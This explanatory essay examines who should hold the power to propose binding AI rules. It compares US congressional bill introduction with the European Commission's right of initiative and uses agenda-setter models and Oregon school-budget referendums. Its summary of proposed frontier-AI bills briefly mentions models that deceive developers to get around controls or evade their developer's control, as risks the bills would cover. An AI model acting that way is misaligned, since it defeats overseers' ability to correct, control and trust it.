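# Who should have the power to propose binding AI rules: lessons from the European Commission's right of initiative

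## Who may propose a law and why it matters

The right of initiative is the legal power to propose the draft law that the adopting bodies need before they can act. In the United States, every member of Congress holds it. Senator Adam Schiff of California used it on 3 December 2026 to introduce the MONITOR Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, which he announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service. He did not need anyone's consent. In the European Union, a majority of all members of the elected Parliament (361 out of 720) can only ask the European Commission, the Union's executive, to propose a law, under Article 225 of the consolidated Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016). If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons, and the matter can end there.

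Parliament made such an Article 225 request on 17 December 2025. By 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, it asked for a law on algorithmic management, meaning software that monitors workers or helps to make decisions about them. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) lists fairly detailed provisions: human oversight of every such decision, written information for the workers concerned, and a ban on processing data about their emotional states. Parliament had agreed on what the law should contain, but its request was not a bill, so the Union still had no draft to vote on.

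Most democracies sit somewhere between these two. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, a guide for members and their staff, says that legislators in other countries generally lack the power to initiate legislation. That is legally wrong, since almost every country lets members of parliament introduce bills, alone or in groups. In Germany, for example, a bill from the floor needs the signatures of a parliamentary group or of five percent of the Bundestag, according to Nussberger (2008), a paper for the Venice Commission (the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law). European governments may as a rule introduce bills too, and in Poland only the government may introduce the budget and some other financial laws. The guide's claim is closer to the truth in practice, since Dutch governments take the lead in drafting more than 95 percent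 of laws, and only about a tenth of the laws that the French parliament passes start with its members. The EU is unusual because its legislators almost entirely lack the power to introduce bills themselves, however little they might use it.

### Five powers over one law

People who argue about who "makes the rules" often treat five powers as one: proposing a text, scheduling a vote on it, amending it, adopting it, and withdrawing or vetoing it. Different actors can hold these powers, and an actor with only one of them can sometimes stop a law.

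A member of the US House of Representatives proposes a law by dropping a signed bill into the hopper, a wooden box in the chamber. *Introduction and Referral to Committee*, a guide on THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former legislative website, explains that the member needs no permission. House rules also don't limit how many bills a member may introduce. The Congressional Research Service counted about 20 bills and resolutions per member per two-year Congress between 1973 and 2018. For most EU law, by contrast, the Commission is a sole proposer, meaning that nobody can adopt a rule on a matter without its proposal.

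A proposal cannot become law until somebody puts it to a vote. In 2017–18, House members introduced 8,840 bills and resolutions, and the House passed 1,321 of them, or 14.9 percent. AI bills have also stalled before a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed their own AI bill but could not schedule a vote on it, were pressing congressional leaders to hold one (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

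Gatekeeping means keeping a matter off the agenda. The Commission can do this by not proposing a law, just as a congressional leader can by not scheduling a bill. Either way the status quo continues, whether that is an existing rule or no rule at all. But an unscheduled bill is still a public text with named sponsors, which others can study, copy or reintroduce in the next Congress, whereas a refused Article 225 request leaves only a list of what Parliament wanted. Ridley (2021), who describes the Commission as a "legislative gatekeeper", notes that such requests are rare, partly because an absolute majority is hard to assemble and partly because Parliament fears that overuse would weaken them.

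The proposer's first draft matters more when lawmakers have less power to amend it. Under an open rule they can change a proposal before voting on it, while under a closed rule they can only accept or reject it. Most EU law is made under a relatively open rule. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, can both amend the Commission's text, though the Council generally needs unanimity for amendments that the Commission has rejected. For some decisions, such as admitting new member states, Parliament can only consent or refuse. The US House comes close to a closed rule when it considers a bill under "suspension of the rules", a procedure for measures with broad support that limits amendments and requires a two-thirds majority.

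In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass a bill in identical words, and the president must normally sign it. In the EU, Parliament and the Council must both approve a law, and the Commission has no vote.

The Commission can withdraw a proposal while Parliament and the Council are still working on it. An American sponsor has no comparable power. Once the House has numbered a bill and referred it to committee, usually on the day it is introduced, the sponsor cannot withdraw it. Even a cosmetic correction requires a floor amendment, and the House may take up the bill after its sponsor has resigned or died. The president can veto a finished bill, but two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto.

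### What a frontier-AI law contains, and who writes the details

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its backers, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan leads, is the least prescriptive.

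The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers the July version of FRONTIER. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and undergo an independent audit every year. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days with a written finding. Each renewal would require a new finding. Developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

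Much of this would remain open after Congress had voted. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of a framework, the licensing of verifiers, and the criteria for what counts as a substantial change to a model. This is rulemaking, in which an agency makes detailed, binding rules under a power given to it by statute. The Under Secretary would publish a draft, take comments and issue the final rule without another vote in Congress. American courts accept such delegation as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

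"Let one regulator propose the rules" can therefore mean two different things. It can mean that the legislature may not pass a statute on frontier AI until the regulator sends it a draft, which is roughly the Commission's position in the EU. Or it can mean that the legislature can pass a statute whenever it likes and leaves the details to the regulator. In the second case, the regulator both drafts and adopts the detailed rules, so it has more power within its field than the Commission has over EU statutes. But it cannot keep the legislature from acting, because any member may introduce a bill to change the statute.

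The July text would let the Under Secretary raise, by rule, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending above which developers come under the act, but not lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore use this power to exempt developers without going back to Congress, but not to bring in smaller ones.

### Four yardsticks

Speed is the time from a demand for a rule to the rule itself. Measuring it requires two starting points, the first formal demand and the formal proposal, and two end points, adoption and application (the date from which people must comply). In the case of the EU's AI Act, Parliament voted on 20 October 2020 by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, for recommendations on a legal framework for AI, as Silicon Republic reported. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament endorsed the negotiated text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions,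 according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. The endorsement came about 41 months after Parliament's request and 35 months after the proposal, but before the Council's formal approval and the dates of application.

In Congress the demand and the proposal often fall on the same day, because a member who wants a law can introduce one. Measuring only from the proposal would leave out the wait for a sole proposer to act and make the EU look faster than it is. Counting only the laws that passed would make Congress look better than it is, because most of its bills never pass. The FRONTIER bill had six sponsors from both parties when it reached the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but it had not been adopted by early December, so such a count would leave it out.

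Coherence is how well a jurisdiction's rules fit together. One can measure it by looking for terms that two laws define differently, overlapping duties that make a company report one incident twice, and conflicts in which nobody can tell which law prevails. A later law that exists mainly to repair earlier ones is also evidence of poor coherence. Parliament showed some concern for coherence in its 2025 request by asking for protection at least equivalent to that in the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation and two other laws. Setting that minimum does not by itself prevent overlap.

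Federal countries have a blunter tool called preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its targets included laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such preemption removes conflicts between laws, but it can also remove a state rule that covers more than the federal one. None of the three December bills preempts stronger state laws.

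Scope is the set of known risks that a rule covers. To measure it one needs a list of the risks that people had already documented at the time, and then checks which of them the text reaches. A good deal turns on definitions. For the July FRONTIER text a catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk of a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to contribute in one of a few ways:

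- by helping someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- by conduct, without meaningful human oversight, that is a cyberattack or would amount to a crime such as murder or theft
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The bill would not cover a foreseeable accident with 40 victims and little damage, or the emotional surveillance of workers that Parliament wanted to ban. It also applied only to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development, because it would let a federal agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

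Capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, consistently shifts the rules that govern it toward its interests and away from the public interest. It is the hardest of the yardsticks to apply. A researcher can compare changes between drafts with what companies asked for and with records of meetings and lobbying. A match does not prove capture, because officials may have reached the same view on their own, or the companies may have been right. The researcher also has to show that the public lost something and that the shift went beyond a single favour. Where industry has persuaded a gatekeeper to propose nothing, there are no drafts to compare, so the evidence has to come from requests that were ignored or refused and from the reasons given for refusal.

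### Two rival expectations

Supporters of giving one body the sole power to propose laws expect faster and more coherent rules, while critics expect narrow rules that serve special interests. Both could be right about the same arrangement, because they judge it partly by different standards.

The case for speed and coherence starts with having one office draft proposals. That office can check each new proposal against existing law, and the legislature does not have to choose among rival texts, as Congress would with MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER. The office can also do preparatory work before anybody votes. When Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management, it wanted the Commission to first carry out an impact assessment and test the effects on competitiveness and on small and medium-sized firms. *The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (Best, 2021) supports the Commission's rejection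 of a separate right of initiative for Parliament largely on such grounds, known in Brussels as Better Law-Making. Industry can also take part under an open right of initiative. In Washington, interest groups may help draft bills, and a member may introduce one "by request" on an outside group's behalf.

Critics object to the same concentration of power in one office. An industry that wants no rule on some risk has to persuade only that office, and if it succeeds, a majority in the legislature cannot put the risk back on the agenda. Even without lobbying, the office has leverage, because those who vote on its proposal must compare it with a status quo they may like even less. Economists modeled this effect formally and tested it on school budgets in Oregon. The European Parliament's own complaint is more about democracy. In Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative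 initiative*, Paulo Rangel, the member responsible for its report on the subject, called a general right of initiative for Parliament possible and desirable, and suggested that the member states might revise the treaties for that purpose alone.

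## Oregon school budgets: what a sole proposer can extract

In Oregon in the 1970s, only a school board could propose a budget for its district. Voters could accept or reject the budget in a referendum, but they could not amend it or put a rival one on the ballot. If they rejected it, the board could still levy a sum the law allowed without a vote. That sum was based on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by six percent a year, so each dollar spent in 1916 had become about 25 dollars by 1971. Many districts had a base of zero, so they could levy nothing without a vote. In some districts the schools closed for several months after voters rejected the budget.

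Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, saw these referendums as a possible test of a general model. Economists had usually assumed that elections push public spending toward the amount the median voter wants, because a candidate who offers anything else loses to a rival who offers exactly that. A school board that is the sole proposer has no rival, so it can offer any budget the median voter prefers to the status quo, even if that voter would like a different budget more. Many budgets meet this condition when the status quo is a closed school.

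Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and spend as much as it can on the new one. Voters will approve a very expensive replacement if the old bridge is nearly falling down, but only a modest one or none if it is in good repair. Under a sole proposer, the size of the new bridge therefore depends on the condition of the old one, whereas in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a bridge worth building does not. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget that every voter thinks is too large.

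### The highest proposal that passes

A simple formula follows if voters dislike a departure from their ideal equally in either direction. Call the median voter's ideal M and the status quo q, and suppose that q is below M. The median voter accepts a proposal x if it is no further from M than q is:

|x − M| ≤ M − q

The largest x that satisfies this is 2M − q. A voter prefers the higher of two budgets whenever her ideal lies above their midpoint. The midpoint between q and 2M − q is M, so everyone who wants more than the median voter also accepts 2M − q. Any higher proposal moves the midpoint above M and loses its majority.

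Romer and Rosenthal's proof does not require this symmetry. They show that when the status quo is below the median voter's ideal, lowering the status quo never lowers the budget that passes. If the status quo is at or above that ideal, no increase can pass. Without symmetry, though, the deciding voter need not be the median voter, and in the bridge example the deciding voter changes with the bridge's state of disrepair.

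The same arithmetic applies to the strictness of a rule. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 10, and the median legislator prefers 5. If no rule exists and legislators cannot amend the proposal, she accepts anything up to 10, so a proposer who prefers 9 gets 9. If a rule of strictness 3 is already in force, she accepts nothing above 7, so the same proposer gets 7.

Voters can therefore be better off when the proposer may impose something without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". If the proposer at 9 could impose a 3 on its own authority and needed a vote only to go beyond that, the outcome would be 7. If it needed approval for any rule at all, the outcome would be 9, twice as far from what the median legislator wants.

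A lenient proposer also does well when there is no rule. If it prefers a strictness of 3 and the status quo is 0, it proposes 3, and the legislature accepts because the only alternative is no rule. Critics of a sole proposer fear this kind of narrow rule. But if a rule of strictness 4 were already in force, the same proposer could not weaken it, because the median legislator would vote against any move away from 5.

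Under an open rule, however, legislators can amend any proposal to 5, which beats every other position in a majority vote. The proposer can therefore choose only between 5 and the status quo. If the status quo is 0, a proposer whose ideal is 3 still makes a proposal, because 5 is two points from its ideal and 0 is three points away. A proposer whose ideal is below 2.5 is closer to 0 than to 5, so it proposes nothing.

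| Proposer's ideal | Status quo | Outcome under a closed rule | Outcome under an open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 (no proposal) |

Amendment rights therefore let legislators fix narrow proposals, but they can also lead the proposer to propose nothing. With a proposer at 2, legislators would get a weak rule if they could only vote yes or no, but no rule at all if they could amend freely. The proposer and the median legislator would both prefer a rule of 3 to no rule, but the legislators cannot bind themselves to stop amending at 3. Since the European Commission mostly works under an open rule, the model suggests looking for its power in the proposals it does not make.

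The model also applies to laws that expire. In the late 1970s Congress was considering "sunset" legislation, which aimed to get rid of outdated federal programs by requiring fresh authorization at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could have the opposite effect on programs a majority would never let die, because the agency could use the threat of a lapse to ask Congress for more. Expiry can also help a lenient proposer. A proposer that prefers 3 can't change a permanent rule of 5, but once that rule has lapsed, it can offer 3 under a closed rule and get it.

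### The evidence from the referendums

If the median voter always got her way, two Oregon districts with similar residents would spend similar amounts, whatever they had spent in 1916. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) tested this in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, using 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated the effect of the fallback budget together with each district's demand for schooling, which they based on family income, the tax cost to a typical household and the number of students per family. They estimated that schools needed at least about $211 per student to stay open. The average first proposal was $957 per student, and boards whose fallback was just below the $211 minimum proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than boards just above it. The estimate of this difference is not very precise (a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 4 to 25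 percent), but it has the sign the model predicts.

In the same data, voters' ignorance of state aid had a larger effect than their fear of closure. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, which they kept even if the budget failed, but voters behaved almost exactly as if the aid did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30 percent, roughly twice the effect of the fear of closure. It also increased that fear, because nearly every district would have been above the $211 line if voters had counted the aid. Legislators who depend on a sole proposer for their facts could be in a similar position, though they have staff and hearings that Oregon's voters lacked.

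*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found the same pattern in later Oregon referendums, held between 1981 and 1986. Large districts used inadequate tax bases and an implied threat of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to give.

The evidence so far compares different districts under the same rules, and districts that spent little in 1916 may differ from the others in unmeasured ways. A constitutional amendment provided a better test. Oregonians approved it on 19 May 1987 by 223,417 votes to 178,839, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. The amendment, known as the safety net, let a district levy as much as it had in the previous year without asking its voters again. A no vote now left the district with last year's budget, whereas before it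 had often meant a budget of zero or close to it.

In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to test the model again. They compared budget-setting before 1987 with the years from 1987 through 1990, when the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in nominal dollars. They found that this safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The amendment took effect statewide at once, so other changes in Oregon in those years could distort a simple before-and-after comparison. But the finding agrees with the 1971–72 figures, which avoid that problem because they compare districts within a single year.

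The safety net also had drawbacks. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reports that 48 of the state's 303 districts relied on it by May 1989. The worst off may have been the 5,600-student Josephine County district in the southwestern timberlands. Its revenue was $800,000 lower than two years before. It had laid off 65 employees, had no art, music or physical education teachers, and had temporarily stopped running school buses.

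The model helps explain why so many districts got stuck. Suppose a board had used the threat of closure to get a budget of 9 from a median voter who preferred 5. Under the new law, that 9 became the next year's status quo. Voters would reject anything higher, and a board that wanted to spend more had no reason to propose less. The board therefore kept its past gains until inflation eroded them. Oregon's legislature tried to give such districts new tax bases in 1989, but 58.89 percent of voters rejected the plan, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. In November 1990 voters approved Measure 5, which effectively ended local control of school finance, according to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022).

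A veto is more useful to voters when they can live with the result of using it. Feld and Matsusaka studied all 26 Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998 and estimate that cantons spent 19 percent less per head where voters had to approve spending above 2.5 million francs in a referendum. They were not testing Romer and Rosenthal's model, but their result fits it, since Swiss voters who reject a new road keep the roads they have.

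### A proposer who can come back

Oregon's voters judged each school board offer on its own, but legislatures return to the same matter repeatedly. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one agenda setter makes every proposal over a fixed number of rounds. In each round she offers an alternative to the current default. If a majority prefers the alternative, it becomes the new default, and the default after the last round becomes law. The legislators look ahead to later rounds, and she cannot commit in advance to later proposals.

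One might expect voters with foresight to hold her back. An example with four policies and three voters shows why they may not.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer the default, Z, to W, so W would lose unanimously in a direct vote. But a proposer with three rounds gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W.

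We can see this by working backward. In the last round the default is X, and W passes because voters 1 and 3 prefer it to X. In the round before, the default is Y and the proposer offers X. Voters know that accepting X leads to W, and that if they refuse, she will propose X again in the last round and win, because voters 1 and 2 prefer it to Y. They are therefore choosing between W and X, and voters 1 and 3 again choose W. The opening vote works the same way. Accepting Y leads to W, while keeping Z with two rounds left would let her reach X. Voters 1 and 3 vote yes all three times and end up with W, which every voter likes less than Z, the policy they started with.

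This works because the four policies are what Ali and colleagues call manipulable, meaning that for every policy other than the proposer's favorite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Their main theorem is that, given enough rounds, she gets her favorite from any starting point if and only if the policies are manipulable. With a finite list, one round fewer than the number of policies is always enough.

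The condition normally fails when all positions lie on a single scale. If the proposer's ideal is 9, the median legislator's is 5 and the existing rule is at 3, one offer gets her to 7. She then wants to move up and a majority wants to move down, so no further proposal suits both, however many rounds remain. The same is true of every position between the median's ideal and her own. The results in the 0-to-10 table therefore hold even if the proposer can try again.

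With two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the proposer's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. With three or more, it almost always holds if people judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, even when the voters nearly agree with one another and the proposer is far from all of them. It also holds whenever the proposer can add money transfers to the package. Three rounds are then enough under any voting rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

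A law on frontier AI covers several issues, such as which developers it applies to, how often auditors visit and how large the fines are. If the legislators who want strict audits also want wide coverage and heavy fines, they in effect disagree along a single scale, and the median legislator still limits what a sole proposer can get. But if coalitions differ from one issue to the next, the proposer can play them off against each other. She then gains from putting separate issues into one package, even including one on which she already has what she wants.

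The theorem depends on a known last round. Ali and colleagues compare their result with earlier models by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which talks can go on without limit. In those models, the proposer does no better than with a single offer and sometimes does worse. In the four-policy example, she would get only Y. Voters would refuse X because they know she would then move from X to W, and a majority prefers Y to W. She does best with several rounds and a deadline, so she has a reason to invent a deadline if there isn't one.

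Organized voters could also resist. If voters 1 and 3 agreed to reject everything, they would keep Z, which both prefer to W. But voter 3 would have to keep the agreement even in the last round, when the proposer would offer her favorite policy, Y. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such blocs weaken a proposer. This matters for parliaments, where parties exist partly to hold such agreements together.

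### How well the assumptions hold

Oregon's school boards did not know exactly what voters would accept, although the simplest version of the model assumes that the proposer does. With perfect knowledge, they would have asked for the most that a bare majority would tolerate, and every budget would have passed narrowly. But in the 1971–72 sample, 42 of the 111 districts lost the first vote. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent.

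*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had extended the model to uncertain turnout and repeated votes. The extended model implies that a board with several chances should start with a high budget and then lower it. But of the 42 boards that lost their first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than two percent. All 42 eventually won, 25 on the second vote, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as school closure came nearer, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed sides. The boards' ignorance delayed their budgets but apparently did not reduce them much, which is a reason to doubt that a sole proposer is always quick.

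A proposer may also want something other than the largest budget. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, analyzed referendums in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Both had much the same power to propose, so the results of that power depend partly on who holds it.

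Romer and Rosenthal asked, but did not settle, whether competition between two proposers would bring the outcome back to the median or leave some of the monopoly power intact. A small extension of the 0-to-10 example gives a partial answer. Suppose that no rule exists, that votes follow a closed rule, and that a second body with an ideal of 6 can make the final offer if the legislature rejects the first. The median legislator, at 5, now compares the first proposal with 6 instead of 0, so she accepts only something between 4 and 6. A first proposer at 9 gets 6, down from 9, and one at 2 has to offer 4. The first proposer also can no longer prevent a rule by proposing nothing, provided that somebody schedules a vote on the second body's text.

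The model also takes the proposer's ideal as given, although outsiders have reason to try to change it. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give larger campaign contributions to legislators with procedural authority. What an industry could gain depends on the amendment rule. Suppose there is no regulation at present, which is 0 on the scale, and lobbying moves a sole proposer's ideal from 9 to 3. Under a closed rule, the outcome also falls from 9 to 3. Under an open rule, it stays at 5. But if lobbying moves the proposer's ideal to 2, the proposer stops proposing because 0 is now closer to its ideal than 5, and the outcome under the open rule drops from 5 to 0.

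## The European Commission's right to propose: the rules and its measured influence

The legislators who vote on the European Commission's proposals can amend them, unlike the voters who decided on Oregon school boards' proposals. But the Commission has two defences that the school boards lacked. The Council must be unanimous to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes, and the Commission can withdraw a proposal, although the EU's Court of Justice limited this power in 2015.

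### Who can start an EU law

Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, Parliament and the Council can adopt a legislative act only on a proposal from the Commission, unless the treaties provide otherwise. Legislative acts are the EU's basic laws. The Commission then adopts many of the detailed rules as implementing or delegated acts. Implementing acts make countries apply a law in the same way, while delegated acts supplement or amend the law's less essential parts. Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act, but they do not write it.

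Best lists the few exceptions. A quarter of the member states (seven of the 27) may propose laws on police cooperation and criminal justice. The European Central Bank may make recommendations on some financial and statistical matters, and the Court of Justice and the European Investment Bank may request changes to their own statutes. Parliament may propose rules for its own elections, for the duties of its members and of the European Ombudsman, and for its inquiries. None of these covers the internal market, the field in which the EU regulates most products, including AI systems.

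Even where member states share the right of initiative, they have left nearly all the drafting to the Commission. They put forward three drafts as soon as the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, and the Commission produced a rival proposal to one of them, on interpretation and translation in criminal proceedings. By 2020 member states had used the right only once more, to move the European Police College from the United Kingdom to Hungary.

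Everyone else can only ask the Commission to make a proposal. The Council can do so by a simple majority of its members under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and Parliament has a similar power under Article 225. The Commission may refuse either request if it gives reasons.

Under Article 11(4) of the Treaty on European Union, citizens can invite the Commission to propose a law if they collect a million signatures, with enough support from citizens in at least seven member states. The Commission then has six months to respond. Best reports that by May 2020 organizers had submitted 97 such initiatives, the Commission had registered 74, and five had gathered enough support. Two of the five helped shape later proposals, on drinking water and food law. Campaigners want the Commission to be required to draft a law whenever an initiative succeeds, but it has refused.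 If the Commission does nothing, Parliament's rules allow Parliament to follow up with an Article 225 request, which the Commission may also refuse.

National parliaments have a formal power to object but none to propose. Each country has two votes and eight weeks to object that the states could do what a proposal covers just as well themselves. If a third of all the votes are against the proposal (a quarter in criminal justice), the Commission must review it, but can keep it unchanged if it explains why. National parliaments had reached this threshold three times by May 2020. They have also made suggestions. In 2015 the British House of Lords led a request on food waste that 16 parliamentary chambers signed. The Commission replied, but it has consistently rejected a formal procedure for such requests.

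### Changing a proposal against the Commission's will

The Council can normally adopt a Commission proposal by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Article 293 requires unanimity to amend the proposal over the Commission's objection. If 26 governments want stricter audits than the Commission proposed, but the Commission and one government object, the 26 must accept the proposal as it is or go without a law.

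The Commission can also alter its own proposal at any time until the Council has acted. If it adds an amendment to its proposal, the Council can adopt that amendment by qualified majority. The Commission can therefore choose which compromises need the support of 15 governments and which need all 27. A small country in the minority may value this, because the others cannot outvote it on an amendment unless the Commission accepts the change.

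The unanimity requirement does not apply in conciliation, the last stage of the ordinary procedure. If Parliament and the Council still disagree after two readings, a committee with equal numbers from each negotiates a joint text, which the Council can accept by a qualified majority even if the Commission objects. Article 293 also exempts several budget procedures. But most EU laws never reach conciliation. Parliament and the Council usually settle them at first reading in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that include the Commission. The Council has not yet formally acted at that stage, so the Commission can still insist on unanimity or withdraw its proposal.

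### The power to withdraw and its limits

The treaties do not mention a Commission power to withdraw proposals, and Poptcheva (2015) describes the power as controversial. The Court of Justice ruled that it exists and set limits on it in a case about emergency loans and grants to countries outside the EU.

Parliament and the Council had to pass a separate law for each loan. In 2003 Parliament asked for a general law to speed up the process, and in July 2011 the Commission proposed one. Lawmakers would set the conditions in advance, and the Commission would approve each loan under the supervision of the member states. The Council wanted to keep a separate law for every loan. Parliament at first preferred an option between the two, but in January 2013 it accepted the Council's view. The Commission had offered a compromise that month. It then warned at several meetings that it might withdraw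 the proposal, and it withdrew it on 8 May 2013, two days after the chair of the member states' ambassadors had written that an agreement appeared very close. According to Best, this was the first time in nearly 20 years that the Commission had withdrawn a proposal to stop lawmakers from adopting a text.

The Council sued, and ten member states supported it. They argued that the Commission could withdraw a proposal only for objective reasons, such as when events had made it obsolete or negotiations had made no progress for a long time. If the Commission could withdraw a proposal whenever it disliked an amendment, they said, it would have a veto and the Council's right to amend would mean little. They also pointed out that voters elect Parliament and that the ministers in the Council answer to national parliaments.

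In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the Council's case. It held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted, but that this does not amount to a right of veto. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if they challenge the withdrawal in court, support those reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments". It may withdraw a proposal if a planned amendment would prevent the proposal from achieving its objectives and so leave it without a purpose, but it must first take account of the concerns behind the amendment.

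The Commission met this test easily. Its main aim had been to end the practice of passing a separate law for each loan, and the amendment would have kept that practice. Its withdrawal letter cited a treaty article but gave no reasons. The judges accepted this because the Commission had explained itself often enough at earlier meetings.

Lawyers can read the judgment as a defeat for either side. Ankersmit (2015), in *Curtailing the Commission's right to withdraw*, stresses that opponents can now challenge a withdrawal on both procedure and substance. Poptcheva emphasizes that the Court for the first time called the power to withdraw inseparable from the right of initiative. Poptcheva's point may matter more in practice, because the judges measure an amendment against the proposal's objectives, which the Commission writes. The more precisely the Commission states them, the more easily it can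 later argue that an amendment defeats them.

The power to withdraw a proposal can help lawmakers, because a lenient proposer that fears amendments might otherwise propose nothing. The power does more harm when the Commission changes its mind after making a proposal, because new commissioners have taken office or an industry has persuaded the old ones. Lawmakers can then lose a law they had good reason to expect.

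The Court may soon have to rule on a withdrawal of this second type. In 2023 the Commission proposed a law on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that companies must use to comply with a technical standard. The proposal was meant to help smaller firms negotiate with tech giants, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it on 16 July 2025. Parliament sued on 14 November, and its members backed the lawsuit 11 days later by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's notice, *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026), Parliament argues that the Commission ended the procedure prematurely, without legitimate grounds backed by cogent evidence, and failed to make its reasons clear.

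The 2015 judgment established that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose, but it left open which other reasons are sufficient. The patents case, which appears to be still pending, could settle that. Even if Parliament wins, the law may come too late to be of much use in its present form. MLex, a regulatory news service, points out that by the time of a judgment, the patent landscape will have changed since the Commission proposed the law in 2023.

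### Why the founding states wanted a sole proposer

The monopoly began as a protection for small countries. When the six founding states negotiated the Treaty of Rome in 1956, the larger ones were to have more votes in the Council. The Dutch delegation opposed this and pointed to the Commission's right of initiative as a guarantee of objectivity. Under the compromise, 12 of the 17 votes could pass a Commission proposal, but any other measure also needed the support of at least four countries. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, so together they could outvote the other three members only if the Commission had made the proposal.

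Under the version of this rule that survives, a qualified majority in the Council takes 20 of the 27 states instead of 15 when the Council acts without a Commission proposal. The founders also expected the Commission to find compromises between national interests and to consider the community's long-term interest, even when people who lost out from integration put pressure on their governments. These are good reasons for an independent proposer in a union of unequal states. They would also apply to an international body on AI, but they are much weaker within a single country, where nobody needs protection from a larger member state.

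The Commission now relies more on a second justification, the quality of its preparation. Best traces this change to the 1990s, when governments began to want less legislation, and to a crisis at the Commission in 1999. Supporters also argue that a single drafting office can refuse demands that serve special interests. The argument from quality depends on the Commission doing the preparatory work. When Parliament approved a new agreement with the Commission in March 2026, it complained that the Commission did not indicate whether new laws would come with an impact assessment, or properly justify leaving one out. The argument about special interests assumes that the Commission is harder for lobbyists to persuade than members of Parliament are.

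Another common defence is that the EU is less unusual than it looks. In Verfassungsblog's *Stresses and Strains* (2025), Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, calls it "fallacious" to say that a body without the right to initiate laws cannot be a real parliament. He writes that most national parliaments in Europe also rely on their governments to propose legislation and manage the agenda. Most members of parliament lack the staff and expertise that ministries have for writing bills.

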